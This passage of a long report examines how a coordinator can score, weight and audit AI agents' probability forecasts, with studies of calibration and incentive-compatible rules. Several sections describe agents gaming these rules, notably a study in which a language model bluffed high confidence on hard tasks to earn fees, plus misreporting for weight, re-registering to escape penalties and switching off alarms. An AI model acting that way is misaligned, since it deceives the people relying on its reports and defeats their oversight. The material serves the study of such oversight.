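| Confidence scaled by recent accuracy | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
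| Recent accuracy only | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

*MARGIN* had the lowest error after the change to harder programming problems, but four of the five alternatives beat it when there was no earlier record. Memory length probably explains much of this. A method that remembers 200 answers was still counting results from the easy problems even after all 144 hard ones. When Armstrong gave *MARGIN* a memory of about 200 results, its error after the same change rose from 0.13 to 0.47, about the same as that of the methods it had beaten. Using one band instead of three made almost no difference.

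### Counting failures more heavily

A coordinator worried about overconfidence might lower an agent's reputation quickly after a failure and raise it slowly after a success. Armstrong proves that this makes the estimate wrong even after a very long record. The running average settles where its expected upward and downward moves are equal. If θ is the true success rate, u the update rate after a success and d the rate after a failure, that point is

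uθ / (uθ + d(1 − θ)).

If failures count three times as much as successes, an agent with a true success rate of 80% ends up with an estimated rate of 57%. Its estimated odds of success are 4:3 instead of 4:1, the same distortion that a tripled one-off penalty produces in an agent's report. The estimate is right only when successes and failures count equally.

When Armstrong regraded the MBPP programs more strictly, setting the update rate for failures to four times the rate for successes raised *MARGIN*'s ECE from 0.03 to 0.27. The same setting raised ECE only from 0.13 to 0.17 when the tasks changed from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, where most answers were wrong, and that difference could have been chance. Updating more strongly on failures does little damage when most answers really are wrong, but it also makes the coordinator slow to notice an improvement.

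The theorem assumes that the agent's results don't depend on how the coordinator counts them. That assumption is reasonable for a model with fixed weights that never sees its record, but it may not hold for an engineer, or for a developer who tunes an agent to win more work.

### When agents care about their weight

An agent that wants influence will try to maximize its weight, and even with a proper loss, honest reporting may not achieve that. Suppose the coding agent believes the risk is 20% and expects the other two forecasters to report 20% and 40%. Under the exponential rule above, it maximizes its expected share of the weight by reporting about 17%.

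Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study agents that care about their weight before the coordinator divides it by the total. Honest reporting always maximizes such an agent's expected weight exactly when the number that multiplies the weight is itself a proper score. Multiplying by 1 − η × Brier loss, where η is the learning rate, meets this condition because the expected weight then falls linearly with the expected loss. Multiplying by e^(−η × Brier loss) fails it because the exponential flattens out as the loss grows, which makes it too lenient toward agents that were confident of success and failed. At a learning rate of 2, an agent that believes its risk of failure is 20% would maximize its expected weight by reporting about 4%. At a learning rate of 0.1 it would report 19%, so slow updating nearly removes the problem.

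Updating by absolute error has a worse effect, since agents then round every belief to 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight, a poll aggregation website, rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. In their example, one expert thinks an event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so with equal weights the reports tie, although the experts' true beliefs clearly favor the event. In the worst case, an aggregator that always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it has four times the loss of the best expert, compared with about twice when everyone is honest. Basing the weights on a suitable proper score reduces the factor to about 3.4. But if the aggregator's own loss is absolute error, Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that a broad class of methods can't bring average regret down to zero when experts care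 about their weights.

Freeman and colleagues argue that agents usually care about their *share* of the weight, because doubling every agent's weight would leave their influence unchanged. That brings back an incentive to misreport, even under the rule 1 − η × Brier loss. Suppose an agent believes the risk is 50%, and its two rivals both report zero. If the migration fails, the rivals lose weight, so any given weight becomes a larger share of the total. The agent therefore gains more from a good score after a failure than after a success, and at a learning rate of ½ its best report is about 53%.

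Their remedy treats each agent's share as money and has the agent stake part of it, using the wagering scheme of Lambert and colleagues described earlier. The new share is

old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)],

with η at most ½. The shares automatically add up to 1, so there is no final division to distort the incentives. An agent can't change its old share, and its expected new share is highest when its expected loss is lowest, so a truthful report is best. In the migration example, with η at ½, a failure moves the three shares from a third each to 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that every rule of this general kind that keeps agents honest amounts to a wager in which the shares stay positive and their total stays fixed.

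The coordinator gives up little accuracy by using a rule that rewards honest reports. The rule's regret over T jobs with K agents is guaranteed to be at most 2√(T ln K). This matches the best possible growth rate for losses in general, though exponential weights do better for the Brier loss. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football, which covered 267 games a season. It performed almost identically to the standard rule it modifies, and both did worse than exponential weights. But the forecasts came from an existing contest, so the test could not show how much better the reports would be if people knew that the rule rewarded honesty.

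The proof also assumes that an agent looks only one job ahead. An agent that cares about its share several jobs later can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. They adapted the event lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues to remove this gain completely, but that version performed worse on the football data, especially with many forecasters. They expect the simpler rule to be the better choice in practice.

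### When the coordinator sees only the agent it chose

All these updates need a result for every agent. If a company asks three agents for a patch and tests only the patch it uses, it gets a result for one agent, and the other two agents' records go out of date.

Armstrong tested this by updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each question. After the switch from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, *MARGIN*'s ECE was 0.46, compared with 0.13 when every model was updated. The five alternatives did worse, with ECEs between 0.55 and 0.64. Models that the coordinator seldom chose kept their corrections from the easier HumanEval problems, which left their confidence too high.

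The usual solution is to choose every agent occasionally and scale up the chosen agent's loss, as in the random audits described earlier. But if an agent is rarely chosen, a single scaled-up loss could push its share below zero. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by guaranteeing each agent a minimum chance of selection. Their rule remains truthful, but its upper bound on regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Going from a thousand jobs to a million therefore multiplies the bound by 100 instead of about 32.

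Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, show that honesty does not require this slower learning. A small adjustment to the recorded losses brings the growth back to roughly √T. They also give a rule that needs no division. After each job, the rule takes from the chosen agent an amount proportional to that agent's share and loss, and redistributes it among all the agents in proportion to the squares of their shares. The agents remain truthful because every share is still a straight-line function of the observed loss.

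These guarantees compare the coordinator with the single best agent over the whole period. They don't ensure that the coordinator will quickly notice when an agent it rarely chooses has improved, or when the work has changed, as it did in Armstrong's test. Testing a random sample of unused patches would address that more directly, if the company can afford it.

### The Confidence Game

In the October 2026 model by Arghal and colleagues, reputation is the engineer's belief about whether her agent is honest or strategic and how able it is. The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The engineer wants to delegate only the easy tasks. When she delegates a task, she uses the result to update her beliefs about both the agent's honesty and its ability. A strategic agent tries to collect as many fees as possible over two rounds.

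Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the strategic agent cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behavior. If the engineer expected every report to be honest, she would believe that any task on which the agent reported high confidence was easy, and she would attribute a failure to bad luck. The agent would then gain by claiming high confidence on a hard task, because it would collect the fee and lose none of its reputation for honesty if the task failed.

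How often the agent bluffs depends on what it would lose by failing. If its reputation is strong enough to survive one failure, it reports high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next round's fee, it weighs that risk against today's fee. If hard tasks fail 85% of the time, for example, a bluff earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then always bluffs if it values today's fee at more than 85% of the next, and otherwise bluffs some of the time. When it bluffs only some of the time, greater patience doesn't make it bluff less often. It does bluff more often when the engineer trusts it more, because the engineer is then readier to blame a failure on bad luck.

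A strategic agent can also gain by reporting too little confidence, but only in the unusual case where the engineer regards a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always give high reports on easy tasks, so she can hold this view only if she thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. In such an equilibrium, the strategic agent gives low reports on its easy tasks and high reports on some of its hard ones.

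#### A language model in the agent's place

The 56% bluffing rate reported at the start is an average over 100 versions of the game, in which Arghal and colleagues varied the engineer's beliefs and the relative value of the two fees. In 75 of those versions, the language model bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks.

Where the theory says that an agent should always bluff and the present fee counted most, the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its restraint seems to have come from misjudging the payoffs rather than from honesty. The researchers also asked it what it expected to earn from each signal, and where the two amounts differed, it chose the signal with the higher expected earnings 95% of the time. However, it estimated a 68% chance that the engineer would accept a high report when she was certain to accept it, and it expected a failure to damage its reputation more than it would have.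 A model that predicted the engineer better might bluff more.

In the further test with real mathematics questions, the incentive also made the reports less informative. Outside the game, the model's average confidence was 0.285 higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, but inside the game it was only 0.139 higher. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside. A correction like *MARGIN*'s could lower the inflated 90% to 74%, but it couldn't restore the information the reports had lost about which answers were right.

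Arghal and colleagues then calculated that, with the bluffing measured in the first experiment, an engineer who takes reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, she would still lose about 48%, because 71% of the original loss comes from information the reports no longer contain. If every agent were strategic, an engineer who trusts reports would be better off without an agent unless at least 64% of agents were of the more able kind. These figures combine a model's measured behavior with an engineer's calculated response, and no real engineers took part.

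### Are harsher updates justified after all?

*The Confidence Game* gives some support for penalizing failures heavily. An agent bluffs on every hard task if its reputation can survive a failure, but may hold back if it could lose the engineer's trust. With *MARGIN*'s update rate, one failure lowers an estimated accuracy of 80% to 77%, which is unlikely to deter an agent. If a failure counted three times as much, the estimate would fall to 70%.

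Honest agents sometimes fail too. Suppose the company drops any agent after its first failure on a job with a stated risk of 5%. Over ten such jobs, it would almost certainly catch an agent that hides a true risk of 50%, but it would also drop 40% of the agents whose 5% reports are accurate. If it waits for three failures in ten jobs, it still catches 95% of the agents hiding a 50% risk and drops only about 1% of the honest ones. An agent that bluffs on only one job in ten would usually escape both this test and a harsher average, and the theory predicts such partial bluffing from an agent with something to lose.

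Updating reputation more harshly after failures also ignores the agent's forecast. An agent that warned of a 60% risk loses as much as one that forecast 5%, so a careful agent learns to refuse difficult jobs. A proper score distinguishes the two, with a loss of 0.16 for a failure after the 60% forecast and 0.90 after the 5% forecast. A coordinator that wants a stronger deterrent would do better to attach larger consequences to that score, for example by assigning more of its future work according to the agents' shares. It can then interpret the reports using a separate average that weights successes and failures equally. Using one number for both deterrence and interpretation produces the 57% estimate for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

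Neither Armstrong nor Arghal and colleagues tested harsher updates on agents that change their behavior in response. In the Confidence Game experiment, the model bluffed in much the same pattern whether or not its reputation could survive a failure, so deterrence might depend more on what a model believes about the rule than on the rule itself.

### Starting again under a new name

A severe penalty has little effect if the agent can escape it by registering again. Suppose new agents start with a reputation of 70%. The agent that succeeds 80% of the time but has an estimate of 57% when failures count triple could then gain by registering again, even though it had done nothing wrong. *MARGIN* has a similar weakness, because a new model starts with a factor of 1. A model whose confidence the coordinator discounts by a third could remove the discount by changing its name.

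The coordinator can reduce the temptation by giving newcomers only low-value jobs until they have built up a record. This holds back honest newcomers too, and the company may miss a good agent. If the developer can afford it, the coordinator can require a refundable deposit instead.

If every registered agent starts with equal weight, a developer can also gain weight by entering copies. With ten copies against two rivals, it starts with 83% of the total instead of a third. The coordinator can avoid this by using the staking rule and giving each developer a single share, since a developer gains nothing by splitting its stake among copies.

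A new name can also mark a real change in an AI system. The new version of a model may be better or worse than the old one, so its predecessor's 200 migrations are only partly relevant. Ignoring the old record would let an agent shed a bad record with a cosmetic update, but keeping it in full could leave the coordinator correcting errors that the new version no longer makes. One compromise is to keep the old counts but scale them down. If the coordinator counts 160 successes in 200 as 16 in 20, the new version starts near its predecessor's reputation, and its own results soon outweigh the inherited ones.

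## Rare, late and unobserved outcomes

An agent that understates a small risk can keep a good reputation for a long time, because only failures provide evidence against it. Suppose the coding agent reports a 1% risk for every migration and the true risk is 3%. The company wants to wrongly accuse an accurate agent at most 5% of the time and detect this agent's understatement at least 80% of the time. The usual normal approximation gives about 240 migrations. The exact binomial calculation gives 301, with the company objecting if seven or more fail. (Objecting at six or more failures in 262 migrations falls just short, with a 4.96% false accusation rate and a 79.98% detection rate.) If the agent reports 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is 3 in 10,000, the approximation gives about 24,000 migrations and the exact calculation about 30,250.

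Both tests require seven failures, and by the end an agent whose true risk is three times what it claimed will have caused about nine on average. At $10,000 per failure, the company would lose about $90,000 to learn that the risk was 3% rather than 1%. If a single failure could ruin the company, it can't run either test.

Comparing two forecasters can take even longer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark in which AI agents forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. An agent's edge on a question is the Brier loss of the market price minus the agent's own. If the event has probability q, the market says b and the agent says p, the variance of that edge is

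4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

For events with even odds and agents whose forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, detecting an average edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as above. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. In the published leaderboard, which is simulated, the best agent had an edge of 0.0049 after 350 forecasts, with a standard error of 0.0036, so its edge could easily be luck.

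Their formula implies that the company would need about 1,800 migrations to establish that a rival who reports 3% is better than the agent that reports 1%. The two would score equally well if the true risk were 2%, so the company now has to show that the risk is above 2%, not just above 1%.

Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that tournament organizers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. An agent's mistakes can take much longer to show up, and if a bad migration corrupts records that nobody opens for three years, the company will have replaced the agent before it can score the agent's forecast.

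In the worst cases, the failure itself prevents the forecast from being scored. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her afterwards for accuracy. The employee is paid only if the firm survives, so her best report is zero whatever she believes.

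### Random audits

If checking outcomes is expensive, the company can check a random sample and divide the loss on each checked job by the probability of checking that job. The table shows a truthful agent that believes its risk is 5%.

| | Loss after a failure | Loss after a success | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company checks every job | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
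| Company checks one in ten | 9.025 if checked, otherwise 0 | 0.025 if checked, otherwise 0 | 0.0475 | 0.64 |

The expected loss is unchanged, but the variance is more than ten times as large.

If the company checked every job with the same probability, the agent would still do best by being honest without the division, but it would have less at stake. As Lehmann points out, any chance of a check is enough in theory. The division becomes essential when the company checks some reports more often than others. Suppose it checks half of the jobs with a reported risk of 10% or more and one in twenty of the rest. Without the division, an agent that believes the risk is 20% expects to lose 0.08 by reporting 20% and less than 0.01 by reporting 9.9%. With the division, the expected losses are 0.16 and 0.17, so the agent does better by reporting 20%.

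Audits rely on the company choosing jobs at random, the agent being unable to tell which jobs will be checked, and each check revealing what happened. They save money on checking, but they don't shorten the wait for rare failures. If the company checks one job in ten, it needs 3,010 migrations to collect the 301 results in the first example. It can do better by checking suspicious jobs more often, as long as every job has some chance of being checked and each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

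### Near misses and early signs

A company could also score something that happens sooner or more often than the harm itself. The simplest way is to give the forecast a deadline. Suppose 10% of migrations fail, but only half of those failures show within a month. If the company counts a migration as a success whenever no failure has shown after a month, it will push an honest agent toward reporting 5%. It should instead ask separately for the chance that a failure appears within a month and the chance that one appears within a year.

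Using near misses to estimate the risk of harm requires an assumption about how often such incidents end in harm. Suppose one migration in 100 damages some records. A backup usually restores them, but in one damaged migration in 100 the backup is faulty and the data are lost for good. The chance of permanent loss is the product, 1 in 10,000. The company can test the agent's forecasts of damage within a few hundred migrations. But if the backup is actually faulty in 3% of damaged migrations, the company would need 301 damaged migrations, or about 30,000 migrations in all, to find out. Near misses therefore barely reduce the number of migrations needed if the company has to learn from the same record how often damage leads to permanent loss. It needs other evidence, which it could get by restoring a few hundred backups on a test machine.

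The number of near misses can also stop predicting accidents once the company rewards agents for keeping it low. An agent might, for example, switch off the alarm that records them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one of the main obstacles to useful forecasting tournaments on risks to humanity's survival.

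*Choice-matching* asks each person two questions, one whose answer nobody can check and one whose answer can be checked soon. Part of each person's pay depends on how accurately people who gave the same answer to the first question forecast the second. In Lehmann's example, the first question is about fusion power in 2100 and the second is about a fusion milestone in 2030. A skeptic does best by giving the skeptical answer about 2100, because she expects other skeptics to forecast the milestone most accurately. This works only if people see the two questions as linked. In a Warsaw study that paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation, only 54% of participants thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related.

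### Scoring against other agents' reports

When nobody will ever check the outcome, an agent's report can only be scored against what other agents say. Suppose a reviewing model reads the logs after each migration and raises an alarm if the migration appears to have corrupted data. It raises an alarm after 70% of the migrations that corrupted data and 10% of those that didn't. If the company scored the coding agent by treating the alarms as the true outcomes, an agent that believes the risk is 5% would expect an alarm 13% of the time and would report 13%.

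Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this bias. Let m be the share of failures that the reviewer misses (0.3) and a the share of successes that trigger a false alarm (0.1). Let L₁ and L₀ be the agent's Brier loss if the migration failed or worked. The surrogate loss is then

- after an alarm: [(1 − a)L₁ − mL₀] / (1 − m − a)
- after no alarm: [(1 − m)L₀ − aL₁] / (1 − m − a)

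An agent that reports a 5% risk of failure loses 1.3525 if the reviewer raises an alarm and gains 0.1475 if the reviewer doesn't. If the migration failed, the reviewer raises an alarm 70% of the time, so the agent's average loss is 0.9025. If the migration worked, the average loss is 0.0025. These are the ordinary Brier losses, so the agent's expected score is the same as if the company knew the true outcome. But for an agent that correctly believes the risk is 5%, the variance of the score is 6.6 times as large, and it grows without limit as m + a approaches 1, where alarms are equally common after failures and successes.

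The company also has to know m and a, and Liu and Chen show how to estimate them using only the agreement between reviewers. Suppose 20% of migrations fail and three reviewers with the error rates above judge each migration.

1. Count the alarms. A given reviewer raises one on 22% of the migrations, a given pair both do on 10.6%, and all three do on 6.94%.
2. Compute (0.0694 − 0.106 × 0.22) / (0.106 − 0.22²) = 0.8. This is the sum of the two alarm rates, the one for failures and the one for successes.
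3. Compute 0.8 × 0.22 − 0.106 = 0.07. This is their product, so the two rates must be 0.7 and 0.1.
4. Decide which rate belongs to the failures. If it is 0.7, 20% of the migrations failed, and if it is 0.1, 80% did. The company only needs to know that failures are less common than successes.

The company can do without separate reviewers by giving each job to three agents and scoring each agent against another's report. To do this, it turns a stated probability into a random verdict with that probability. With enough jobs and agents, honesty is then each agent's best strategy whatever the others do, provided every agent treats all its jobs the same way.

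#### Agreeing on nothing

Older methods of *peer prediction* pay an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's. If every reviewer always says "no problem", all the reports match, and everyone can earn at least as much as by being honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. These workers soon coordinated on uninformative reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The comparison favored the flat fee because the game was unusually easy to manipulate and honesty took no effort.

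Liu and Chen's method detects this case, because reviewers who never raise an alarm have m = 1 and a = 0, and it then scores everyone zero. Silence no longer scores higher than honesty, but an agent whose peers are all silent gains nothing by speaking up.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that is easier to explain. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups, and rewards each forecaster for being close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

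Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that this resembles Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges win by choosing the face that the other judges will choose. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on 500 million after serious modeling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work at all, and no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If all of them know that one forecaster will do the work regardless, only agreement on 500 million remains stable.

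Forecasters who are scored against another group's forecast have a reason to ignore private information, since the other group may not have it. Using large teams reduces this problem. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time.

### Agents that share a model

That answer fails for 50 copies of one language model. If they all search the same way, either all of them find the article or none does, and the chance of missing it stays near 90%.

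Surrogate scoring has the same problem, because its equations assume that reviewers err independently once the outcome is fixed. Suppose the three reviewers are identical copies that all raise alarms on the same 18% of migrations. Then pairs and triples also agree on an alarm 18% of the time. Steps 2 and 3 give a sum of 1 and a product of 0, which would mean that the reviewers catch every failure and never raise a false alarm.

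Reviewers that are copies of one model are no safer if their answers vary a little. Suppose that 20% of migrations fail, half of them in a way that the model can't recognize. Each copy independently raises an alarm on 90% of the recognizable failures and on 10% of all other migrations. Any one copy then raises an alarm on 18% of migrations, any two both do on 9%, and all three do on 7.38%. The same rates would occur if only 10% of migrations failed and each copy caught 90% of the failures, so more data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake. An agent from another developer that correctly reported a 20% risk every time would lose 0.01 more per job than one that reported 10%, so the company would reward agents for leaving the unrecognized failures out of their forecasts.

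Random audits can expose errors in estimates based on reviewers' agreement. If the audits show that the true failure rate is 20%, putting that rate into the equations gives a false-alarm rate of about −3%, which is impossible. The company can also use the audited jobs to measure the reviewers' errors directly.

An organizer that has audits may not need peer reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two ways of paying for unchecked reports, peer prediction and a constant amount, by how many spot checks each needs to support honesty. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". With constant pay, the checks don't have to outweigh any profit from coordinated answers.

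Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model predicts a second model's answer, with and without seeing a third model's answer. The third model's answer counts as informative if it improves the prediction. But a mistake that the second and third models share also improves the prediction, so the choice of models matters as much as the scoring formula.

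### Comparisons with real outcomes

Researchers test these methods on questions that do have answers. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 proven forecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The figures are median errors relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

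| Condition | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Panel of proven forecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring matched outcome scoring on central forecasts and did slightly but significantly worse on the whole range. However, Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a more skilled panel, not a group like themselves. The panel members were also competing for a prize based on real outcomes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for scoring forecasters against experts who are themselves judged on real outcomes than for scoring two groups only against each other.

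In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) tested surrogate scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. They found that the scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that don't use outcomes. The forecasters were people, so the result doesn't carry over to copies of one model.

A simpler method scores each forecast against the group's average forecast. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues tested such a scheme on a geopolitical tournament in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) and found it competitive with outcome scoring when there were few questions. This is plausible because an average forecast of 3% is a much steadier benchmark than the outcome of a single event. Lehmann also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

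When effort matters, betting on real outcomes seems to motivate people more than betting on other people's answers. In another experiment that Lehmann describes, participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra unpaid work to get evidence. Those who bet on the true answer did the most extra work, those who bet on other people's answers did less, and those on flat pay did the least.

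Some of the apparent successes have little to do with the formulas. The *Bayesian truth serum*, a relative of peer prediction, is so hard to explain that most experimenters just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann finds that this claim reliably makes answers more accurate, but the results would have been the same if the experimenters had not used the scoring rule at all. The claim may also be false, since honest answers earn the most only if the other participants are honest too, and people who discover this may stop believing it.

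## How well people and AI systems are calibrated

Weather forecasters have few of the problems described in the last section because they forecast rain every day and soon learn whether it fell. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, compared American forecasters' probabilities with the weather that followed and found the probabilities well calibrated.

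The forecasters were well calibrated and got daily feedback, but we can't tell how much the feedback contributed, because the study had no comparison group that forecast without it. The forecasters also had years of practice, computer guidance to start from, and no reason to prefer one answer to another, all of which may have helped.

### Volunteers, superforecasters and experts

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence about causes. Starting in 2011, it recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, conflicts and other world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues examined three years of these forecasts in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). They found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and that overconfidence was greatest among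 the most confident forecasts.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. Volunteers who received training had better calibration and resolution than those who did not, as did those who worked in teams compared with those who worked alone. Because assignment was random, training and teamwork very probably caused these improvements.

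The effect of scoring is harder to isolate because all the volunteers received Brier scores. Scoring on outcomes reduced errors in the reciprocal-scoring experiment by Karger and colleagues, but that experiment measured accuracy, not calibration.

After each year, the project put its best 2% of forecasters, the *superforecasters*, into elite teams. They did even better there, but the project had selected them for their skill, so their results don't show what the same treatment would do for an average volunteer. Superforecasters had better resolution as well as better calibration. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

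Both superforecasters and subject experts did worse at forecasting AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they made forecasts about long-run threats to humanity and about shorter-run questions that could be checked within a few years. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress on three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI systems achieved by June 2025.

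This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. If the three results were independent, a calibrated forecaster who gave those probabilities would see all three happen only 2.3% of the time. But the same advances drove all three, so they may amount to little more than one surprise, and events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 21% chance should sometimes happen. The participants also waited years for these results, but nobody can tell whether the delay mattered because there was no comparison group with faster feedback.

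### AI systems on outside events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting world events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench. The benchmark combines questions generated from data series, such as stock prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

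The evidence that AI systems match superforecasters is uneven. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI. It was between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which leaves a fair chance that superforecasters are still better than those systems. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

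Two forecasters with the same accuracy score may not be equally well calibrated. Forecaster B in the earlier tables, whose forecasts were too extreme, had a Brier score of 0.2225. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was worse at separating risky migrations from safe ones could get the same score, for example by sorting them into two equal groups with failure rates of about 27% and 53% and forecasting those rates. Telling the two forecasters apart requires a reliability diagram or a breakdown of the score into its components, neither of which a leaderboard rank provides.

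#### Copying the market

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. It points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work together and update more often. It also notes that on questions where GPT-4.5 was given the market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. Both points are reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

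In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, as of 11 August, with the market prices they had been given, to see how much the forecasters added. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price. None beat it after correction for the number of tests, but Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Correcting for 527 tests also makes a small real advantage hard to detect.

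Copying market prices may be a good way to forecast an election, since the copied forecasts will be well calibrated if the market is. But no market prices the risk that a coding agent's next migration will fail, so a system that is well calibrated only because it copies market prices might not be when it forecasts its own work.

#### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and its cup covers a wide range of events over about four months. Participants earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, according to the Hindustan Times. The human entrants may not have been the world's best forecasters. In a Metaculus tournament that ended in the spring, nine of ten professional forecasters outscored every individual bot on the 99 questions they shared.

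The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. Developers can give a bot old information, compare its forecasts with what happened, change its instructions and run it again with its memory wiped. No human forecaster can get this kind of feedback, and it could well improve calibration, but the Cup doesn't test whether it does. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that many tests that replay old questions leak information about the answers, which would make a system look more accurate than it is.

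#### What direct measures of calibration show

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had higher expected calibration errors on entertainment and technology. A good record of forecasting elections is therefore limited evidence about forecasts on other subjects.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have had by always answering 50%. According to the study, superforecasters typically have a Brier score of 0.15 to 0.20 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 to 0.05. Those figures come from other questions, so they show only roughly how far the model was behind.

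Good calibration may also come from a correction outside the model. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, adjusts its forecasts by Platt scaling, the curve-fitting method described earlier. A coordinator can benefit from such a system even if the underlying model is not well calibrated.

### AI systems on their own success

Models are much less reliable when they predict their own success. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to estimate, before trying, their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

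Agents that review finished work also overestimate its chance of success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts after the coding agents had finished, the average forecast was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual success rate of 35%. The averages were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all their methods, 62% of forecasts for failed patches put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of forecasts for successful patches put it below 30%.

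#### Unsolved mathematics

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model on much harder problems. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each and attempted them with web access, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model had expected to resolve about 54 of these, but it resolved 9.

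| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
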